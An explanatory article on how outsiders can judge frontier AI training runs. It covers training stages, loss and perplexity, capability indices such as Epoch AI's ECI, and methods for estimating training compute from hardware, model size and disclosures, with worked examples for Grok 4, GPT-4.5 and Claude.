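# Judging frontier AI training runs from outside: partial results, leaks and company claims

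## How a frontier model is trained and what outsiders can see

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Nearly all are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more of it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers inside it. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind sets these parameters in a training run, one continuous job in which thousands of specialised chips use data to adjust them.

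Frontier training runs last weeks or months and cost large sums, and hardly anyone outside the company can test the result until the developer releases something. But investors have to price the company before the model exists, and regulators may need to prepare for abilities that nobody has measured yet. They rely on size estimates, executives' remarks, leaks and a few early figures, and how useful this evidence is depends a good deal on which stage of development it comes from.

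### From trial runs to release

The companies with the largest models publish little about how they train them, so the best view of the process comes from developers who publish more. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline for training the largest one. That model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 1,024 chips, far below frontier scale. But the order of the stages is much the same in *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a 1-trillion-parameter model trained on 8,192 chips.

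Developers start with trial runs on small models. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and ran many of its data experiments on models of 1 billion or fewer. Microsoft AI built a "scaling ladder" of eight sizes of one design. To judge a proposed change, the team trained models at several sizes, fitted a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from compute) to the old design, and worked out how much more compute the old design would need to match the new one. It used several sizes because the benefit of a change often shrinks as compute grows. A rumour that a new method works well in small trials is therefore weak evidence about a large run.

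All this experimenting costs more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took about 10 per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at about 12 and 23 per cent, with wide margins of error. The rest was spent on trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released.

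The next stage is pretraining. The model receives passages from a very large body of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the main phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on 512 chips, then 35 days on 1,024. Shorter phases on selected data and long documents, which many developers call mid-training, added about two and a half days. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens in its main phase and 3.55 trillion afterwards. The result is a base model, which predicts text well but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant or carry out long tasks.

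Everything done to the base model after that is post-training. The Olmo team trained its base model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which software scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Microsoft AI's version of RL, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Post-training took the Olmo team about nine days. The team spent much of that time repeating training with different settings, since theory gave little guidance about which to use, and lost at least one of about five days of RL to stability problems.

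Developers test the model throughout training, and more intensively near the end. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, the version that reasons step by step before it answers, about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. That figure excludes the earlier research and applies only once the training recipe is settled.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found in a sample of 38 large language models that training time at the frontier has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than roughly nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. If the trend continues, frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029.

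### Loss and log-perplexity

During a run, developers mainly watch the loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so a lower loss is better.

Suppose a text begins "The train to Leeds" and continues "was delayed by snow", with each word a single token.

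| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| was | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| delayed | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| by | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| snow | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The four logs add up to 3.218, and dividing by four gives a loss of about 0.80. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of minus the loss turns it back into a probability, here 0.447, which is the typical probability for the right token. This is a geometric mean (the fourth root of the four probabilities multiplied together), so it is slightly below the ordinary average of 0.4875. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.2. A model that always split its probability evenly among 2.2 tokens would have the same loss.

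If the loss falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the typical probability of the right token rises from 0.407 to 0.449, an increase of about a tenth. This increase compounds with each token, so the probability of a whole 100-token passage rises by a factor of e to the power of 10, or about 22,000.

Microsoft AI prefers loss to exam-style tests during pretraining because loss takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on whether a base model can handle the format of a multiple-choice question. Loss has two limits that matter to outsiders. It measures prediction, and a model that predicts a programmer's next token well may or may not be able to finish the programmer's task. It is also an average per token, and developers cut text into tokens in different ways, so two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Microsoft AI avoided the second problem in its comparison with other developers' base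 models by measuring loss per byte of text.

### Compute, checkpoints, held-out data and the capabilities index

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is different from both training time and the number of chips. OpenAI said that training gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download, took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That would take about nine days on ten thousand chips, or nearly three months on one thousand. The stages of training also differ in how many operations they perform per day. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller model, reports 5.7 × 10²² FLOP in total, about 97 per cent of it in pretraining. Mid-training lasted 7 days, compared with 23 for pretraining, but accounted for only 2 per cent of the operations because it ran on far fewer chips and used them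 less efficiently.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Developers save them often, mainly so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint is a working model, so staff can also test it. Most figures that emerge from an unfinished run describe a checkpoint.

Held-out data is data that a developer keeps out of training so that it can test the model fairly. Published tests spread quickly across the web, and a model may have memorised any that appeared in its training text, so developers turn to private material. Microsoft AI uses unpublished code and problems that it commissioned from specialists. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a set that OpenAI drew from its own codebase to measure 13 base models.

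To judge finished models, outsiders rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Epoch AI combines 41 of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to keep models comparable after individual benchmarks become too easy. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rates a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 per cent for that model.

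### What becomes visible, and when

| Stage | What outsiders usually see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Building permits, grid connections, chip orders, financing | Which run will use the capacity, and how much of it |
| Pretraining | Codenames, staff remarks, anonymous press reports | Size, data, loss, failed attempts |
| Post-training and testing | Selected scores, demonstrations, hints from early users | Weak results, and how many versions the developer tried |
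| Release | The announcement, a technical report, access to the model | Often the compute and the data |
| After release | Independent tests, company filings, occasional disclosures | Runs that led to no release |

Permits and chip orders appear early and are hard to fake, but they describe a data centre rather than a particular training run, and a data centre may serve customers, run experiments or host several training runs at once. Company filings are also firm evidence, but they appear late and report only totals. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, but Denain and Wu still had to estimate how much each model had cost. Their estimate for one MiniMax video model ranged from $5 million to $51 million.

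During pretraining, outsiders mostly have to rely on what people say about the run. Companies normally keep the loss figures, which would settle many arguments, private for commercial reasons. When OpenAI published the losses of its base models in November 2026, its chief scientist acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

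Developers publish scores near the end of the process and choose which ones to include. In its release announcement, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI reported that human judges preferred its model to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The longer technical report also includes a less flattering comparison, in which a larger base model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had lower loss than Microsoft AI's on all four held-out sets. Neither document is misleading, but someone who read only the announcement would have seen only the comparison Microsoft AI chose to put first. Apart from a few evaluators with early access, outsiders can run their own tests only after the model is released.

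### The run, the model and the product

People often use one name for a training run, the model it produces and the product built on that model. The run is the job on the chips. The model is a set of parameters, and one run can produce many models because every checkpoint is one. The product is what customers use, which is a model, usually after several further runs, together with the software, tools and usage limits around it. Codenames add to the confusion because outsiders seldom know which of the three a codename refers to. In late 2025, two codenames for unreleased OpenAI models, Shallotpeat and Garlic, were in circulation, and outside observers disagreed about which had become GPT-5.2.

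Developers can build several products from one base model. The Olmo team made a reasoning version, a version for quick answers and a set of research models from the same base. After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Olmo 3.1 involved no new pretraining, and the extra RL used about 12 per cent as many chip-hours as the main pretraining phase. Microsoft AI instead trained three specialists from one base model (for science and mathematics, for programming, and for helpfulness and safety), merged them, and released a single product after a last round of RL.

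In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's base-model loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the products had improved greatly. He attributed nearly all of that progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort the comparison, and the held-out set was small, so the loss may not have been exactly flat. Even so, for most of that period a new GPT number did not indicate a stronger base model.

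Some runs never lead to a product, or have not yet done so. OpenAI's chart included an internal model that was ahead of everything the company had released but was not attached to any product. A press report that a run has "finished" may mean only that pretraining has ended, and that the company still has to do post-training and testing and decide whether to sell the result.

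## Decide what the run is expected to deliver

Nobody can check a claim that a training run "met expectations" until someone states what they expected. People use the phrase for at least five different results, and a run can achieve some but not others.

### Five questions about one run

It can be unclear whether a run has finished, because a developer may stop pretraining early or restart from a checkpoint after a fault. A forecaster can count the run as finished when the planned pretraining ends or when a product goes on sale, but has to choose one definition before the news arrives.

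A narrower question is whether the final loss matches the developer's own prediction. A miss suggests that something was wrong with the run or the prediction. If the two match, that shows the developer understood its recipe, but it may have predicted only a modest result.

An expectation that the released model will be on or above the trend in ability applies to the model after post-training. Judging whether it arrives on time requires a date from a named person or document and a definition of release, since developers often give a model to selected customers before general sale.

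Whether the run earns back its cost is the hardest question to settle. Denain and Wu estimate that, for OpenAI, the cost may be ten times higher if it includes experiments and abandoned models. Income is also hard to assign to a single run, because subscribers pay for a product that may use several models in a year. Outsiders usually have to use a substitute, such as the company's operating profit over a stated period.

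Suppose an invented developer, Harrow, starts pretraining in January and promises investors a model by June.

| Question | What happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run finish? | Pretraining ended in April, after one restart | Yes |
| Did the loss match the prediction? | Harrow predicted 0.70 and got 0.70 | Yes |
| Was the released model on trend? | It scored 163 in September, when the trend stood at 164.5 | No |
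| Did it arrive on time? | Sales began in September | No |
| Did it repay its cost? | It cost $2 billion and earned $3 billion after running costs | Yes |

It would have been accurate for an executive to say in May that the run had gone to plan, and for a journalist to write in September that the model was disappointing. The delay also changed how the model's ability compared with the trend, since the same score would have been above the June trend of 161.

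### Whose expectations

The question about ability needs a baseline. The usual options are the developer's internal forecast, the improvement between earlier model generations, the industry trend and the developer's own trend.

A developer's internal forecast is the best guide to whether something went wrong, because it accounts for the compute and the recipe. Outsiders hardly ever see it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's "forecasts of a future model's metrics", according to a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

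Comparison with earlier generations is more common in the press, and some 2024 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had fallen short relied on it. The result depends a lot on which earlier model you choose. On Epoch AI's index, the ECI, GPT-5 scored 24 points more than the original GPT-4, which was 29 months older, but only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months before. GPT-5 can also be compared with the industry trend, and it was almost exactly on it. It scored 150.0, and Epoch AI's trend line was at 150.1 on GPT-5's release date, though Epoch AI fitted that line later and partly to GPT-5 itself.

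A forecaster may also compare progress with a specific hope, and progress can fall short of that hope even when it is above trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant that by August models would complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress was slower than that, but the length of task that models could complete was still doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

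### The industry trend and its 2024 acceleration

Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Among non-reasoning models, the best score had risen by about 6 points a year.

Suppose the best score was 160 six months ago. Half a year at 14 points a year adds 7, so an on-trend model released today scores about 167. At the earlier rate it would score 163.

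These two targets are close together compared with the error in the index. Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for recent leading models extend about 3 points either side of the central estimate, and 3 points is about eleven weeks of progress at the current rate. If the new model scores 165, its interval runs from 162 to 168 and includes both targets. The old score of 160 is also uncertain. One release is therefore weak evidence of whether the trend has continued or slowed.

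Models also score above and below the trend line. Epoch AI's line is at 168.8 for 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next model to set a record. If the trend holds, about one such model in twenty will still fall below that range. The line is also a better baseline than the last record, which may have been unusually good. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 161.7 in April 2026, when the line was at 160.1.

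An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, with a 90 per cent increase in the rate of progress. That was five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either the date is approximate or reasoning models were not the whole cause. The current analysis instead has separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was 2 points above the non-reasoning line and 6 points below the reasoning line.

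In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted later data. On three of the measures, including ECI, the best fit was a pair of lines, with the one for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the other. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply.

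The target also depends on the period chosen. A forecaster who ignored the acceleration and drew one line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, would get about 11 points a year. That would lower the on-trend score in the example above to about 165.5.

### Separate accelerations at OpenAI and Anthropic

The industry trend may not describe any particular company. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled, and the company then set most of the records, so its own trend and the industry's became nearly the same. Anthropic's rate did not increase in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Because it had started out slightly higher than OpenAI's, Anthropic caught up and took the lead. On this account, what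 looks like two industry-wide accelerations was one acceleration at each company.

Epoch AI's scores broadly support this. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models behind the current trend line, and Anthropic made one. Anthropic's best score rose at about 11 points a year from July 2023 to June 2024, then 13 a year until September 2025, and then 22 a year until June 2026. Without Claude Fable 5, the last rate is about 16 points a year, measured to late May 2026.

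The cause of the acceleration matters for forecasts. nostalgebraist suggested that both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale RL for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help develop the next model. If nostalgebraist is right, the faster rate may be a one-time change, but if agents are the cause, the rate could keep rising as they improve.

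If the best score six months ago was 160 and belonged to Anthropic, the industry trend gives a target of 167, and Anthropic's recent rate of 22 points a year gives 171. A new Anthropic model that scored 168 would meet the industry target but miss the one based on Anthropic's own trend. The industry trend is better for predicting what the best models will be able to do. The developer's own trend is more relevant to judging whether a particular run went well, but it rests on fewer models and is easier to misread.

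In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautioned that one strong result may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the developer can't repeat. It also matters which models are counted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress using only public models, and then only one family. dprkay favored the interpretation that there was a substantial jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family, followed by a moderate acceleration. Mowshowitz accepted that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, but thought the unreleased ones ruled this out. A forecaster should therefore decide in advance whether to count unreleased models.

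Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. Its scores are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's. In December 2026, Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an unreleased Anthropic model had scored 186.3 on the AECI, against 179.4 for the best public one. Another commenter replied that the higher score was on trend, since Anthropic's recent pace would have produced about 185 by mid-November.

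### What blurs the score

When a test becomes too easy, it no longer separates good models from better ones. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the length of the software tasks that the best model could complete half the time at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and that she already thought her forecast much too conservative. But METR's tasks were nearly saturated, and the estimate's 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end was close to the estimate for the previous model, and the high end was well above what she had expected for December.

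Scores also depend on how much compute a model uses to answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, and Epoch AI scored them at 158.7 and 161.7. GPT-5.5 Instant, released twelve days later, scored 143.6. A question about "GPT-5.5" could have answers up to 18 points apart, which is more than a year of progress.

Index maintainers may also revise old scores. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in the earlier Epoch AI analysis but trailed it by 153.1 to 153.3 in the September 2026 data. METR likewise changed its estimates for many existing models when it added tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

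Models are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) made this point in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's fourth-quarter update. METR had added more open-ended tasks, and others that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives some of the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Long tasks are expensive to time with human testers, and open-ended ones need human graders, so frontier models'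 scores increasingly depend on estimates and opinion.

A model can also be on trend in an index but less useful at work than its score implies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the task lengths implied by ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the implied lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from how evaluators mark the work. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. An investor who cares about office work should choose a measure of office work, even if it is less precise than ECI.

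### Write the question down first

Most of these disputes are easier to settle before the result is known. A forecaster should write down four items for each question. For ability, they might look like this:

| Item | What to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The test, and which version and effort setting of the model count | The highest central ECI estimate for any version of the model |
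| Date | The deadline for release, and the day to read the score | On general sale by 30 June 2027; score read on 31 August |
| Source | Who publishes the result, and what happens if they don't | Epoch AI's public table; no verdict if the model is missing |
| Threshold | The number, and how to treat a near miss | 177 or more is on trend, below 173 is below trend, and anything between is undecided |

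The 177 is Epoch AI's September 2026 line extended to the end of June 2027. The undecided band allows for error in the index and for the scatter of models around the line. Both numbers should fall by a little over a point for each month earlier the model comes out. Adding a probability lets readers score the forecast afterwards. Saving a copy of the table on the day of the reading keeps the original scores available if Epoch AI later revises them.

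## Estimate how much computing the run uses

Forecasts of what a run will deliver usually start from its training compute, measured in FLOP. Developers of the largest models rarely publish this number, so outsiders calculate it from either the hardware or the model. Both calculations are simple multiplications, and nearly all the error comes from their inputs.

### Chips, speed and time

Chip makers publish each chip's peak speed. A training run reaches only a fraction of that speed, called the utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

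Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of them for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At 30 per cent utilisation and 60 days, the estimate halves to 1.5 × 10²⁶. An outsider who knew only the size of the cluster could defend either figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs.

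RL lowers the average utilisation because the model spends much of its RL time writing answers, which keeps the chips less busy than pretraining does. In their work on research spending, Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on a Chinese-market version of the H100, and 5 to 20 per cent for RL. At those rates, a month of RL may involve less than half as many operations as a month of pretraining on the same chips.

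The estimate also depends on the number format. An H100 can do twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and Epoch AI counts both kinds of operation equally, so a wrong guess about the format makes the total wrong by a factor of two.

These errors multiply. Suppose the run used between 32,000 and 100,000 chips, lasted 60 to 120 days, reached 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, and may have used either format. The highest estimate is then 21 times the lowest. But the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the top of the combined 90 per cent range is about 5 times the bottom.

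### Parameters and training data

The other method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model needs.

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the network, which takes about four more, because at each layer the software calculates both how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to pass the error back to the previous layer. If the model goes through the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

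The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model can be used to check the two methods against each other, because its developer published the figures needed for both. The main phase of pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, so this formula gives about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took about 40,700 chip-days on H100s, which at peak speed would have performed 3.48 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two methods agree if utilisation averaged 30 per cent, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range.

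Many of the largest models have a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should include only the active parameters, which are the ones used for each token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is ten times too high. A leaked parameter count is therefore of little use for this estimate unless it is clear whether it refers to total or active parameters.

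The formula is also less helpful for RL. The model has to generate answers before it can learn from them, and generating them takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. An outsider would need to know how many answers the model generated, including any that the developer threw away.

### Where the numbers come from

Most physical evidence concerns whole data centres. Satellite images show when buildings and cooling equipment go up, and permits and grid connections show how much power a site may draw. Neither shows exactly when the chips inside start work. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reported 1.0 gigawatt of capacity at the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. A satellite-based model in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, one of SpaceX's sites near Memphis, was still at its first 110,000 chips in January 2026.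 Epoch AI still gave a one-in-three chance that some of the next 110,000 were running by 31 December 2025.

Power figures are easier to convert into chips. OpenAI estimated that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided this among chip types according to Nvidia's sales and estimated that it was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI's figure covers. It probably covers only computing equipment, but if it also includes cooling and the rest of the site, the power available for computing is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

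Spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100s at market prices, close to the power estimate. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate was about a third higher than the power estimate.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI relied mainly on the memo, allowed for a larger error, and estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.19 million H100-equivalents (842,000 to 1.72 million).

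Chip makers report sales every quarter, but Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running between six weeks and six months after it is sold. On that basis, it estimated that about 69 per cent of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. Technical faults can lengthen the delay. Overheating racks reportedly held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025.

Outsiders who know about a data centre often have to rely on executives' remarks to estimate how much computing a run there uses. Some remarks are specific, such as Elon Musk's statements of how many parameters xAI's models have. Other times, executives claim only "ten times more compute", without specifying which stage of training or which earlier model they mean.

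Outsiders can estimate the size of a model already on sale from its price and the speed of its answers. On the same hardware, a model with more active parameters needs more operations and more memory reads for each token, so it is slower and costs more to run. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, used prices and likely profit margins to estimate the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he explained that he had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one. That gives 78 trillion tokens and about 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute (6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion).

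A low price may reflect a thin margin, newer chips or better software rather than a small model. Nesov also assumed that the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so his compute estimate grows with the square of the model's size. If the model is half as large as he thought, the estimate falls to a quarter.

### Epoch AI's method, and Grok 4 as an example

If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's design and data, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. When it knows too little for either, it may estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. It checks the curves against scores it held back.

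Benchmarks are hard to use for estimating the compute of an unfinished run, because nobody outside the developer has the scores yet. Benchmark-based estimates also tend to be too high for developers with unusually efficient methods, whose models score higher than others of the same size. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency.

Epoch AI labels each estimate by the width of its 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within 10, and "speculative" within 31. A confident estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore runs from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, and a speculative one from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. An estimate is still labelled confident if only the utilisation is guessed. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the chips used and the training time.

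Epoch AI, for example, estimated the computing used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It started with what it knew about Grok 3's training and used xAI's public statements to judge how much larger Grok 4's was.

| Quantity | Estimate | How Epoch AI got it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 246 million H100-hours | Grok 3's training resources, scaled up |
| Training compute | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Largely from xAI's public statements |
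| Electricity | 310 gigawatt-hours | 700 watts a chip, times 2.03 for other hardware, 1.2 for cooling and power losses, and ¾ for average use |
| Cost | $490 million | About $2 per chip-hour |

The chip time is physically plausible. By February 2025 xAI had about 200,000 chips at its first Memphis site, which could have supplied 246 million hours in 51 days. The compute figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Epoch AI has described as the largest of any known run, is harder to reconcile with that chip time. In 16-bit format, the chips would produce 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed, so reaching 5 × 10²⁶ requires 57 per cent utilisation, which is above the typical range. At 40 per cent, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶. If half the hours went to RL at 10 per cent utilisation and half to pretraining at 40 per cent, it would be 2.2 × 10²⁶. Using an 8-bit format could raise any of these totals. Epoch AI described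 xAI's statements as often vague and the uncertainty as significant.

Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 differ even more. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ and marks the estimate as low-precision. But its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the pretraining cost at around $200 million in the main text, and suggests in a footnote that the cost was slightly below Grok 4's. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and $450 million, in line with the footnote, buys 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is two to five times the listed figure. Anyone who quotes one of these estimates should also quote the range.

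### Anthropic's figures for Claude

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people outside the company often overestimate the compute used to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training.

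Anthropic had already corrected an outsider in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025). A budget of $30 million, for example, would buy 15 million H100-hours at $2 per hour, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that the model used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is consistent with this figure, so not every outside estimate was too high.

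Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4 was probably too high. After McCandlish's statement, he accepted that some Opus models must have used less than 10²⁶, most likely versions 4.5 to 4.8. He then guessed about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, which comes to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the old figure. To reconcile the smaller model with Anthropic's prices, he assumed that the chips serving customers run at about 40 per cent efficiency instead of 60 to 70 per cent. He also assumed that training used 16-bit instead of 8-bit precision. These changes are all plausible, but he made them to fit the disclosure, so they are weak evidence that the method would work better next time.

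Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its projection of past trends implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027. McCandlish's statement suggests that one of the leading companies will contribute fewer of these models than its spending would lead people to expect, but it doesn't refute the projection, which covers every developer.

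However, the statement covers only "most" models. Nesov pointed out that this leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10²⁶. He used 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure for the first Fable 5. Anthropic also released new versions of Haiku and Sonnet in 2026, and these smaller models count as much towards "most" as Fable does. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which, if any, exceeded 10²⁶ or by how much.

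It is also unclear what a total should include. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is the original Fable 5 with additional pretraining. Epoch AI includes the compute of an earlier base model, but a company could count only the new training. Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones, and Epoch AI asked whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. Epoch AI noted in an analysis of AI policy that totals often leave out synthetic data and distillation (training a small model on a large one's output). The same model could be above or below 10²⁶ depending on the rule.

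McCandlish had a policy reason to publish the figure, because Anthropic was arguing for a lower legal compute threshold. But the lower threshold would bring more Claude models under regulation, and he acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively. It is reasonable to believe his statement as worded and to infer very little about Fable from it.

### Why a cluster's capacity is not a run's size

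Outsiders can see data centres better than they can see training runs, but a developer with a large cluster may not use all of it for its next model. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s, so an estimate based on the whole cluster would have been about three times too high.

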